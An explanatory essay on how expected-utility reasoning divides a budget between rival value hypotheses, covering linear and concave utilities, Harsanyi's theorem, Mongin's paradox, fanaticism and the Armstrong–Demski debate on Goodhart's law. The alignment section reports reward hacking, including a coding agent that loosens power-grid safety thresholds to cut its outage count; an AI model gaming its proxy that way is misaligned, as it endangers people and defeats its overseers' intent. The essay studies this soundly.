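# Linear and concave utilities under uncertainty about what is valuable: when hedging gives a compromise

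## Dividing a budget when you are unsure what is valuable

Value uncertainty is doubt about what is worth having or doing, rather than about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the case of Alice, who has £20 and can either eat out or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice may know what the nets would do and still not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. She has to choose anyway, and if she can split the money, she also has to decide whether her doubt gives her a reason to spend some on each option.

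Hedging is often right when the doubt is about facts. In a case that MacAskill and colleagues take from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor thinks it equally likely that her patient has one of two conditions. Each condition has a drug that cures it completely but kills anyone who has the other, and a third drug almost cures both. If a cure scores 1, death 0 and a near-cure, say, 0.95, then each risky drug averages 0.5 and the third averages 0.95, so the doctor should choose the third drug even though it is best for neither condition. A divided budget looks like that third drug, but whether the same reasoning supports it depends on features of the problem that are easy to overlook.

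Suppose the trustees of a foundation have 100 units of resources to spend. They are sure that either only human welfare counts (hypothesis A) or only animal welfare does (hypothesis B), and they give A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. A unit spent on one cause does nothing for the other, and no study or argument will ever change the probabilities.

### Expected utility, applied to values

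A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it has utility 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Orthodox decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility, which here is taking the umbrella.

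The same recipe works for doubt about values. A value hypothesis is one candidate utility function that the agent thinks may be the correct one, and the agent's credence in it is the probability the agent gives it. Multiply each candidate utility by its credence, add them, and the result is the mixture utility. If A receives x units and B the rest, and a and b are the two utility functions, the mixture utility of the allocation is

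U(x) = 0.6 × a(x) + 0.4 × b(100 − x).

MacAskill and colleagues argue that we can assign probabilities to basic moral claims even though such claims, if true, are necessarily true. Whether the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7 is also a necessary matter, yet someone who has not worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. They also point out that people often cannot tell whether their doubt is moral or empirical. Someone unsure whether chickens are persons may not know whether she is unsure about what chickens can experience or about what makes a being a person, and it would be strange if she had to settle that before deciding what to eat.

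### Linear, concave and convex value

The best division depends on how a(x) and b(x) grow. A hypothesis is linear in resources if each extra unit adds the same value, however much there already is. It is concave if each extra unit adds less than the one before (diminishing returns), and convex if each adds more. The table gives one function of each kind, where 0 means no resources and 1 means the whole budget.

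| Units received | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x/100 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Concave: √(x/100) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Convex: (x/100)² | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |

Marginal value is the value that one more unit adds. In the concave row, the first 25 units add 0.50 and the last 25 add only 0.13. In the convex row, the first 25 add 0.06 and the last 25 add 0.44. Money is a familiar example of diminishing returns. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, while a pauper could not, because the first ducats matter much more than later ones.

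"Linear" and "concave" describe how utility depends on resources. Utility itself has no diminishing returns, because a gain of 0.1 in utility counts the same in expected utility wherever on the scale it falls. Any diminishing returns to resources must already be in the utility function.

A corner allocation gives the whole budget to one hypothesis, and an interior allocation gives some to each. The proportional allocation is the interior allocation that matches shares to credences, here 60 units to A and 40 to B. Suppose both hypotheses have the same shape. Giving A the whole budget then has a mixture utility of 0.6 in every row of the table, since A scores 1 and B scores 0. An even split has a mixture utility of 0.50 if both are linear, 0.71 if both are concave and 0.25 if both are convex. The proportional allocation does slightly better, at 0.52, 0.72 and 0.28. With the same credences,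 then, both compromises are better than the corner in the concave case and worse in the other two.

### Why the hypotheses need a common scale

Those sums added a number from A to a number from B, and it is not obvious that this is legitimate. Preferences determine a utility function only up to the choice of zero and unit, which are as arbitrary as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery (a random choice between outcomes with stated probabilities) that gives Cardiff with probability 3/4 and Amsterdam with probability 1/4. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. The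 second set of numbers is four times the first plus one, and both represent the same preferences.

Stretching the scale unevenly can change which choice has the higher expected utility. Changing the umbrella utilities from 0, 5 and 10 to 2, 4 and 8 preserves the order of the outcomes, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter to the decision, even though the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary.

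Rescaling a utility function is harmless when there is a single hypothesis, but not when the utilities of two hypotheses are added. Doubling every number in b leaves B's ranking of outcomes unchanged, but it changes the weights in the sum from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.8, as though the trustees' credences had been 3/7 and 4/7. A credence of 0.4 therefore has no definite effect until someone specifies how big a unit of B is compared with a unit of A.

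Even when two hypotheses about what is valuable agree on a comparison, their agreement may not fix a single exchange rate between them. MacAskill and colleagues show this with two moral theories. Utilitarianism adds up welfare. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to gains for the worse off, which one can model by adding up the square roots of people's welfare. Both theories agree that saving two people in identical positions is twice as good as saving one, so one might set the exchange rate by assuming that saving one such person is equally valuable under both. If each year lived counts as one unit of welfare, then saving someone who has lived 16 years and would live 9 more is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to a utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to a prioritarian, a rate of 9 to 1. For someone who has lived 64 years and would also live 9 more, the utilitarian value is still 9, but the prioritarian value is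 √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so the rate is about 16.5 to 1.

In the running example, each hypothesis scores 0 if it receives no resources and 1 if it receives the whole budget. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a similar rule for moral theories, which treats the best available options as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad, so as not to favour any theory. Critics call it arbitrary. The economist Amartya Sen noted that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as one that sets the worst option at 0 and the sum of all the utilities at 1. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to give every theory's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread, but only where the theories have no common unit.

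An advantage of the 0-to-1 scale is that only the credences distinguish A from B when their utility functions have the same shape. But trustees who believe that far more is at stake if B is true cannot express that belief on this scale. They need a different one, which can lead to a different split.

### Where the question came from

The question arose in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, out of a worry about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure of a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes hard for the measure. Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they train systems on a proxy, such as a learned score of human approval. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training, but the link breaks when strong optimization pushes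 the system towards outputs that the proxy's training data barely covered. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that runs software for a power grid and is scored partly on keeping the number of outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. Some researchers hoped that an agent unsure of its goal would act moderately and avoid this problem. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), Stuart Armstrong suggested giving a machine the developers' doubts along with their best guess at the goal. His toy robot, told not to run over a baby, treats the baby as one example of things that matter, and the more of the other objects it expects people to value, the longer the detour it takes around them. Abram Demski replied in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*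 that a mixture of imperfect goals is just another imperfect goal, with only a weak incentive to hedge.

That dispute is sharpest when the agent cannot learn more, so the standing example rules out further evidence. This is a strong assumption. Suppose the trustees could pay c units for a study that would establish for certain which hypothesis was right. They would then put the remaining 100 − c units in the right place and, if value is linear, score (100 − c)/100 whatever the study found. At any price below 40 units, that beats the 0.6 from backing A without the study. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, made the general point in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019): where an agent can learn about the true goal, maximizing the likeliest candidate or the average of the candidates is almost always a worse plan. Marklund and colleagues likewise name continued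 learning of people's preferences as a candidate remedy. Without that possibility, an agent that maximizes expected utility behaves exactly as it would if it were certain that the mixture utility was its true goal.

### What decides the split

How the 100 units are divided depends on the shape of the utility function under each hypothesis, the set of possible actions, and the rule for combining the hypotheses.

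The hypotheses can have utility functions of different shapes. If A is linear and B has the square-root form from the table, moving 10 units from A to B raises the mixture utility from 0.60 to about 0.67, even though A is the more likely hypothesis. The first few units add a lot to B's score, while A loses only a tenth of its score.

The trustees can only divide money between two separate causes. Other agents may find a hybrid good, a use of resources that scores well on both hypotheses, as the doctor's third drug did for both conditions. Or they may face a choice that cannot be divided, so that a lottery is the nearest thing to a compromise. In Armstrong's post, the result depends on the shape of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes that cannot be improved according to one hypothesis without becoming worse according to another. Where the frontier bulges outwards, middle outcomes achieve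 a good part of the value possible under each hypothesis. Where it is flat, a small error in the credences can switch the choice from one extreme to the other.

The rule so far has been to weight each hypothesis's utility by its credence and add the results. The main argument for this rule is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, but there are alternatives. One, which MacAskill and colleagues discuss under the name My Favorite Theory, is to act on whichever theory has the highest credence. In the standing example, this gives A the whole budget, whatever the shapes of the utilities. But suppose the trustees notice that A was really two slightly different hypotheses, each with a credence of 0.3, that imply the same use of this budget. B, at 0.4, now has the highest credence, so the whole budget moves to animals, although nobody has changed their mind about anything of substance. The mixture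 utility stays the same, because the two credences still add up to 0.6. Other rules divide the money in proportion to credence and spend each share as would be best if the corresponding hypothesis were true. Under those rules, the trustees end up at 60 and 40 even if both hypotheses are linear.

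## Harsanyi's theorem: why the combined utility is a weighted sum

The trustees have been adding credence-weighted utilities, but nothing so far shows that they should add them rather than multiply them or use the lower of the two scores. Harsanyi's argument for adding began in welfare economics. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he asked how a society's ranking of outcomes should depend on its members' preferences. He proved that, under conditions that look fairly weak, the society's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

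### The theorem

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function assigns utilities to outcomes so that, of any two lotteries over those outcomes, the person prefers the one with the higher expected utility. Such a function exists if the person's preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that the person can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they also prefer X to Z. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains independence as the condition that adding the same chance of a third prospect to each of two prospects does not change which is better. Continuity means that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

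Suppose that each of n members has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, u₁ to uₙ, and that the group has one too, U. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, a condition that economists call Pareto indifference. Then there are numbers w₁ to wₙ and c such that, for every outcome x,

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c.

The constant c has no effect on choices, but the weights do, and Pareto indifference alone allows some of them to be negative. For example, a group with U = a − b is indifferent whenever both members are, but it treats everything good for the second member as bad. Philippe Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* lists the conditions that rule this out. If the group weakly prefers one option to another whenever every member does, the formula holds with weights of zero or more. If the group's preference is also strict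 whenever at least one member's is and the others all weakly agree, the formula holds with positive weights.

### Why no other formula works

A case with two members shows why the theorem is true, and the trustees' two hypotheses, on their 0-to-1 scale, can serve as the members. Let the trustees' own utility be 0 if the money stays unspent, v if all of it goes to A and w if all of it goes to B. Compare any outcome Z that scores 0.5 on A and 0.25 on B with a lottery that gives A everything with probability 0.5, gives B everything with probability 0.25 and otherwise leaves the money unspent. The lottery's expected scores are also 0.5 and 0.25, so it is as good as Z according to both hypotheses. By Pareto indifference, the trustees must be indifferent between them. The lottery's expected utility for the trustees is 0.5v + 0.25w, so Z must have that utility too.

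The construction works for any outcome whose two scores add up to 1 or less. If they add up to more, the trustees can first dilute the outcome by mixing it with a chance of leaving the money unspent. For example, if both hypotheses have the square-root form, an even split scores 0.707 on each. A coin flip between that split and leaving the money unspent has an expected score of 0.354 on each, which a lottery over the two corners and the unspent budget can match. Half the utility of the even split is therefore 0.354v + 0.354w, so its full utility is 0.707v + 0.707w.

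Mongin's general version uses the same basic argument. Mixing two lotteries mixes everyone's expected utilities in the same proportions, so the combinations of utilities that lotteries can produce form a convex set, meaning the set contains the line segment between any two of its points. The group's utility, as a function of the individual utilities, must mix in the same proportions, and only weighted sums plus a constant do.

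### From persons to value hypotheses

*Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (Hänni and Popper, 2023) applies the theorem to the moral theories a single decision-maker is uncertain between. Riedener (2021) proves a related result for axiologies, which are theories of what makes outcomes better or worse. The mathematics stays the same, but the premises take on new meanings, and some become easier to accept while others become harder.

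Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each member has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. This is a claim about preferences when the members are people, but when they are value hypotheses it means that each hypothesis must rank gambles as well as sure outcomes. Many moral views, as usually stated, don't rank gambles. For example, "only human welfare counts" does not settle whether 50 units for certain is as good as an even chance of 100 or nothing. A theory that only puts outcomes in order, without saying how much better one is than another, also fails the requirement. So does a theory on which no benefit, however large, can justify any risk of a killing, because it violates continuity. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) relaxes completeness by letting a set of utility functions, rather than a single one, represent a member's preferences. It replaces the Pareto principle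 with a dual axiom and obtains aggregation rules that guarantee some kinds of unanimity that the Pareto-based rules do not.

The theorem assumes that the group's preferences also satisfy the axioms, as *Measure of Morality* (2025) makes explicit in its restatement. Critics have asked why a society should have the preferences of one rational individual. Peter Diamond objected that flipping a fair coin to decide which of two people gets a prize can be better than giving it to either one outright, which violates independence. The trustees, deciding as one agent about one budget, are much closer to the individual for whom the axioms were designed. If independence is a good rule under uncertainty about whether it will rain, a further argument is needed to show that it is a bad one under uncertainty about whether animals matter.

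Pareto indifference also looks better justified for hypotheses than for persons. In the social case it competes with other concerns, such as equality between members. For the trustees it means that if two acts are equally good under A and equally good under B, doubt about which hypothesis is true gives them no reason to prefer either act. Perhaps a further value that neither hypothesis captures could give them a reason, but then they have left a hypothesis off their list.

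### How credences enter

The theorem does not fix the weights. Hänni and Popper give the example of someone deciding whether to eat meat, with a credence of 0.8 that only human welfare counts and 0.2 that animal welfare counts equally. Eating the meat raises the eater's welfare by 10 units and lowers the animal's by 100, so it is worth 10 on the human-only theory and 10 − 100 = −90 on the other. With the credences as weights, the total is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, and the person should abstain. With weights of 1 and 0, as in My Favorite Theory, the total is 10 and the person should eat. Both rules satisfy Harsanyi's premises. However, My Favorite Theory violates the requirement that the weights be positive, so if the favourite theory is neutral between two acts, the person has no reason to follow a less likely theory that ranks one above the other.

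Riedener gets credences into the formula by having the agent rank a wider range of prospects, which assign a probability to each pair of a theory and an outcome, such as "B is true and the money goes to animals". One unusual prospect is pressing a button, built by a demon who knows the true theory, that benefits an animal if a general welfare theory is true and a human being if a human-welfare theory is true. Other prospects differ in how probable the theories are. Nobody can choose between these, because no act makes a theory of value more likely to be true, but Riedener argues that comparing them still makes sense. If helping an animal is better according to the general theory than according to the human-welfare theory, then it is worth more when the general theory is certain than when the human-welfare theory is.

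If this wider ranking satisfies the four axioms, the credence in a theory multiplies the utility of an outcome under that theory, just as the chance of rain multiplies the utility of getting wet. For the trustees the result is

U = 0.6 × a + 0.4 × k × b,

where k is the size of B's unit compared with A's. Choices reveal only the product of credence and scale: weights of 0.6 and 0.4 fit credences of 0.9 and 0.1 just as well if a unit of B is worth six units of A. Riedener does not think there is a hidden fact about the right scale waiting for someone to discover it. He proposes to define comparisons of value across theories by means of the agent's ranking of prospects. This gives k a meaning, though it is little help to trustees who have no firm ranking to start from.

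A large enough k lets a hypothesis with a tiny credence control every decision, which philosophers call fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem formally and offers two alternatives, one that averages the scores after trimming the extremes and one that picks the option with the highest median score. Rules like these must violate a premise of Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose someone divides their credence equally between pleasure, knowledge and beauty as the only thing of value. Option X scores 1 on pleasure and 0 on the others, and option Y scores 1 on knowledge and 0 on the others, so each has a median of 0. A coin flip between X and Y has expected scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with a median of 0.5. A median rule applied to expected scores therefore favours the coin flip over both of its possible results, which violates independence.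 Whether avoiding fanaticism justifies giving up a premise is disputed. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper about aligning AI systems with human values, treats the set of theories and their credences separately from the function that aggregates them.

### Concave in resources or concave over utilities

The theorem makes U linear in the utilities of the hypotheses but doesn't restrict how those utilities depend on resources. If A's utility is √(x/100), it is concave in resources, and 0.6a + 0.4b is still a weighted sum. The concavity affects how A ranks gambles. Under this utility, 25 units for certain is as good as a coin flip between 100 units and nothing, since both score 0.5. If A's utility is linear, the coin flip is as good as 50 units for certain.

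Now suppose both hypotheses are linear, but the trustees dislike putting everything on one of them, so they take the square root of each score and maximize 0.6√a + 0.4√b. For sure allocations, this rule gives the same numbers as the weighted sum of two concave hypotheses, so the trustees pick the same split. The difference between the two cases appears with lotteries. In the table, the curved rule values a lottery at the average of the values it gives to the lottery's possible results.

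| Option | Expected score on A | Expected score on B | Weighted sum | Curved rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Everything to B | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Coin flip between those two | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 units each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 26 units each, 48 units burned | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.51 |

The coin flip and the even split are equally good under both hypotheses, but the curved rule strongly favours the split, so it violates Pareto indifference. Trustees who follow the rule would even destroy 48 of their 100 units to avoid the coin flip, although under both hypotheses that outcome is worth 0.26, compared with 0.50 for the coin flip.

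The trustees could instead apply the curved formula to the expected scores. The coin flip and the even split then both get 0.71, so Pareto indifference still holds. But the coin flip now scores higher than giving everything to A (0.60) or everything to B (0.40), even though it always ends in one of the two. This violates independence. Geometric averaging of utilities and Nash bargaining also curve the hypotheses' scores in this way. Hänni and Popper show that each choice made by Nash bargaining maximizes some weighted sum, but the weights can differ from one choice to the next.

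*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) treats this strictness as a fault. Harsanyi's premise about lotteries requires the ethical attitude to risk to match the individuals' attitude, so society may never be more cautious than its members. Harsanyi had defended applying the axioms to society by arguing that acting for others calls for "higher standards of rationality" than acting for oneself. The paper replies that greater caution might be one such standard. This objection is serious for governments but weaker for the trustees, because no hypothesis to which they give any credence recommends burning the 48 units, and it is hard to see for whose sake they would be cautious.

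The trustees who take square roots may instead believe two hypotheses that rank sure allocations in the same way as the linear ones but are more cautious about gambles. If so, they satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises and have merely misdescribed A and B.

### The Sen–Weymark objection

Amartya Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarianism is a claim about the sum of people's well-being, and nothing in Harsanyi's premises shows that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is well-being. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains the problem in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. If u ranks a person's possible lives correctly, so does the square root of u or any other increasing function of u. But only u and its rescalings rank lotteries correctly by their expected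 value. Harsanyi treats that as a reason to measure well-being by u. On Sen's view, well-being could be some other increasing function of u, and then overall good would be the sum of u but not the sum of well-being.

Sen wrote that there was "no obligation" to mean von Neumann–Morgenstern values whenever one speaks of welfare. Harsanyi called this an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", a way for someone to act as a utilitarian while refusing the name. Greaves thinks that they were arguing about a word. She compares their dispute to asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide, which has no answer until someone says whether they mean twice the side, twice the face or twice the volume. On her account, the way people used the word "well-being" before the 1940s settled which lives were better than which but left the size of the differences similarly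 vague, and Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise by using lotteries. She accepts that if the word already had a definite meaning that differed from von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the theorem would show that utilitarianism, even with unequal weights, is false.

Greaves fully accepts a separate criticism, which is that because the unit of each person's utility function is arbitrary, Harsanyi showed at most that the combined utility is a sum with unknown weights. The trustees' k is unknown for the same reason.

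Who was right about the word hardly matters for dividing a budget. Sen agreed that if the individuals and society both obey the axioms, social value in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense is a linear combination of individual values in that sense. But the dispute shows that the trustees can't tell whether a hypothesis is linear or concave from its claims about amounts of value. They need to know how it ranks gambles. Someone who thinks that helping twice as many animals is twice as good may still think that helping 50 for certain is better than an even chance of helping 100. That person's hypothesis is concave on the scale that the theorem uses.

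### Members who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's lotteries have known probabilities, the same for everyone. Mongin asked what happens when the members have their own probabilities, and imagined an insurer who consults a panel of experts about which version of a new policy to sell. The insurer cannot elicit their probabilities, so it asks each expert to rank the versions and tries to build one ranking that respects unanimity. Mongin proved that if two experts differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, the insurer can respect unanimous weak preference only by copying one expert entirely. No ranking satisfies the stronger condition, which also requires the insurer to strictly prefer one version to another whenever at least one expert does and no other expert objects.

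An example from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) helps to show why differing beliefs cause a problem. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets utility 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from the whole. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red and 10 per cent sure that it will be green, and Bob's probabilities are the other way round. Suppose that a group ranking gives their expected utilities equal weight. In the sum, Alice's utility if the cake is red is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. If the cake is green, the multipliers swap. The group would therefore need a utility function that favours Alice nine to one over a red cake and Bob nine to one over a green one, but an ordinary utility function gives slices of cake the same values whatever their colour. The group can avoid this conflict only by giving Alice or Bob zero weight.

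One response is to weaken the unanimity requirement. Greaves reports an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are sovereign over their tastes, but their beliefs about facts do not deserve the same deference. If Alice and Bob agree on a plan only because each thinks the other is wrong about the cake, a third party need not defer to their agreement. Mongin also explored letting the group's utility depend on the state of the world. Fully state-dependent utility removes the impossibility, but the group's preferences then no longer determine its probabilities, and, as he put it, "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". When he added enough structure to determine the probabilities, partial versions of the impossibility returned.

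### Weights that shift with the evidence

If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 each would get from half a cake. No fixed pair of weights produces this policy. The robot always gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two-thirds, always gives it to Bob if her weight is below one-third, and always splits it if her weight is in between.

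The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2017) worked out what the robot must do instead in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the two players' expected utilities, each calculated with that player's own beliefs before the robot sees anything. These points form a convex set because the robot can randomize between policies, and the Pareto optimal policies lie on the set's Pareto frontier. A straight line can touch a convex set at any point on its frontier without cutting through it, and the slope of the line gives the weights. Every Pareto optimal policy therefore maximizes some weighted sum of the players' expected utilities.

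As observations come in, the robot multiplies each player's weight by the probability that the player had given to those observations. If both weights start at 0.5, a red cake changes Alice's to 0.45 and the other player's to 0.05. Alice then has 90% of the total weight, well above the two-thirds at which she gets everything. The weights change as in Bayesian updating, but the better predictor gains influence over the robot's goals as well as its beliefs, as if the players had made a bet and the robot settled it. If the players share the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel and the relative weights stay fixed, which gives Harsanyi's fixed sum as a special case. This is consistent with Mongin's theorem because the robot maximizes expected utility under a fictitious coin flip that decides whose beliefs and utility are correct, which effectively makes its utility state-dependent.

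Critch assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen something that Alice has not, she should learn from him before betting against him. The result also doesn't determine the starting weights. Putting all the weight on Alice is Pareto optimal, though Bob would never agree to it.

The trustees normally avoid this problem. They use the same beliefs about the world under both hypotheses, so the weights don't change. The exception is when a value hypothesis is tied to factual predictions. Suppose the trustees think that a certain pattern in people's considered moral judgements would be four times as likely if B were true as if A were. If they find that pattern, they should change weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.6 × 1 and 0.4 × 4, or about 0.27 and 0.73 after rescaling. Hänni and Popper use a later version of Critch's framework to justify updating moral credences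 in this way. Critch was more cautious, calling the variable that links a theory of the world to a theory of value a fiction and noting that many people regard mixing "is" and "ought" as a mistake. But he also thought that such changes in weights might explain why people sometimes feel they have found the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

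## Linear hypotheses: the whole budget goes to one

If both of the trustees' hypotheses are linear, x units for A score x/100, the remaining units score (100 − x)/100 for B, and the mixture utility is

U(x) = 0.6 × x/100 + 0.4 × (100 − x)/100 = 0.4 + 0.002x.

Moving one unit from B to A gains 0.006 and loses 0.004. The net gain of 0.002 is the same for the hundredth unit as for the first, so the trustees should keep moving units until A has all 100.

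Let a unit be worth v if A is true and w if B is true. Moving a unit from B to A changes the mixture utility by 0.6v − 0.4w, so the whole budget goes to the hypothesis with the higher product of credence and value per unit. Trustees who think a unit is worth twice as much if B is true get products of 0.6v for A and 0.8v for B, so they should give everything to animals. The choice switches from A to B as w rises past 1.5v, and at exactly w = 1.5v every division is equally good.

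### More than two hypotheses

With n linear hypotheses the mixture utility is

U = p₁v₁x₁ + … + pₙvₙxₙ,

where each p is a credence, each v a value per unit and each x a number of units, and the x's add up to 100. Let M be the largest of the products p₁v₁ to pₙvₙ. Replacing every product by M cannot lower the sum, so U is at most 100M. Giving the whole budget to a hypothesis whose product is M reaches that limit, and any allocation that gives something to a hypothesis with a smaller product falls short of it.

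The hypothesis that gets the whole budget can be one that is probably false. If one hypothesis has a credence of 0.10, ten others have 0.09 each and all have the same value per unit, the first gets everything, although the trustees are 90 per cent sure that it is false. In cases of fanaticism, a hypothesis with a very low credence wins because it assigns very large differences in value. Szabo and colleagues describe a firefighting robot with a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in deontology, which judges acts by duties rather than by results. The robot can expect to save two people in the room on the left or one in the room on the right. It goes right because the deontological margin in favour of that room is more than 99 times the utilitarian margin in favour of the left.

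Uncertainty about the value per unit affects the allocation only if it changes the average. Trustees who think a unit for A is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 1.5 should act as though it were worth 1. Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* generalizes this point by treating the true goal as the agent's proxy plus an unknown error. If every possible error is as probable as its opposite, the errors cancel, and the agent maximizes its proxy even though it knows the proxy is flawed. Armstrong thinks people usually know something that breaks this symmetry, namely Goodhart's law itself.

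### The tipping point

At credences of 0.501 and 0.499 the formula becomes U(x) = 0.499 + 0.00002x. The slope is a hundredth of what it was but positive, so A still gets the whole budget.

| Credence in A | Units to A | Units to B | Mixture utility | Mixture utility of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 100 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 0.501 | 100 | 0 | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| 0.500 | any number | the rest | 0.500 | 0.500 |
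| 0.499 | 0 | 100 | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| 0.400 | 0 | 100 | 0.600 | 0.500 |

A shift of 0.002 in credence moves the entire budget. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, a post about dividing money between causes, quotes the philanthropy executive Alexander Berger, who says that someone who puts probabilities on rival views about chickens and multiplies them out ends up with a "really chaotic process" that is likely to put either all of their effort into chickens or none. *Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving* attributes this to ranking the options. Estimates such as lives saved per dollar are noisy and change gradually, but their order changes all at once.

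By the trustees' own credences, though, a mistake near the tipping point loses little expected score. At 0.501, backing B instead of A lowers it by 0.002. If they act on 0.501 when a more careful reading of the same evidence would have given 0.45, their expected score at the more careful credence is 0.45 instead of 0.55. The score under each hypothesis changes much more, because if animals are what matters, the same small shift in credence is the difference between a score of 0 and a score of 1.

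The calculation also leaves out the cost of switching. A foundation whose credences hovered around one half would keep closing one programme and opening another. If the cost is proportional to the money moved, the foundation has a reason to ignore small changes in credence, but still no reason to split the budget.

### The robot that goes left

Armstrong illustrates the same problem with a robot that stands between two squares and can move one step or stay put on each turn. The robot has 50.1 per cent credence that it earns a point for each turn in the left square, and 49.9 per cent that it earns a point for each turn in the right square. It never sees its score. The best policy is to go left and stay there, which earns an expected 0.501 points a turn. Moving back and forth between the squares earns an expected 0.25, because the robot spends every other turn in the middle.

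Armstrong conceded that this feels wrong, but argued that even an agent that cares only about the right square should accept the policy if it has to decide before it learns the credences. Suppose such an agent must choose a rule for another robot. It knows that the robot will be uncertain between the right square and one rival goal, and that each is equally likely to have the higher credence. If the rule is to pursue the likelier goal, the right square has an even chance of getting all of the robot's time. If the rule is to shuttle between the two, the right square is certain to get a quarter of the robot's time. The agent should choose the first rule, although it would regret the choice if it learned that the right square had a credence of 49.9 per cent.

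That preference comes entirely from the turns wasted in the middle, and the trustees waste nothing when they divide money. If B is linear, its advocate is indifferent between an even chance of 100 units and an even split. Armstrong also noted that pursuing the *less* likely goal, or one picked at random, passes the same test. His argument may make it easier to accept giving the whole budget to one hypothesis, but it does not explain why that should be the more likely one.

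Suppose the trustees start with even credences in A and B, then receive evidence that raises one of them to 0.6, and that such evidence points to the true hypothesis 60 per cent of the time. When B is true, backing the favourite gives B 60 units on average, compared with 52 for the proportional allocation, 50 for an even split and 40 for backing the underdog. The same figures hold for A when A is true. Advocates of A and B who each care about what happens if they are right would therefore agree, before the evidence arrives, to back the favourite.

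Both versions of the argument assume a fair contest. If the trustees' upbringing leads them to favour A nine times out of ten even when B is true, backing the favourite gives B only 10 units on average in those cases, so B's advocate should hold out for the even split. Armstrong expects such unfairness to be typical when an AI system learns what people want. Human values are more complex than the proxies for them, so a learning method that penalizes complexity will give the right goal a low credence, and the right goal may not be among the candidates. In that case, he wrote, the designers must find a way to make the right goal more likely or, as a second best, force the system to be fairer between the candidates.

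Value per unit can be unfair in a similar way. Giving people flourishing lives is harder than raising a variable labelled "flourishing lives". Among many candidate goals, those with the highest products will tend to be ones that happen to be easy, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize. Armstrong proposes putting all the candidates on a common scale, though he thinks each standard way of doing so adds small distortions.

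### What a credence of 0.4 guarantees

Demski had already objected, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, to the idea that a hypothesis is safe as long as its weight is not too small. The weights set the rate at which one hypothesis's score is traded for another's, without reserving a share of the resources for either. With weights of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, the trustees should give up a point of B's score whenever doing so gains more than two-thirds of a point of A's, for as long as the opportunity lasts.

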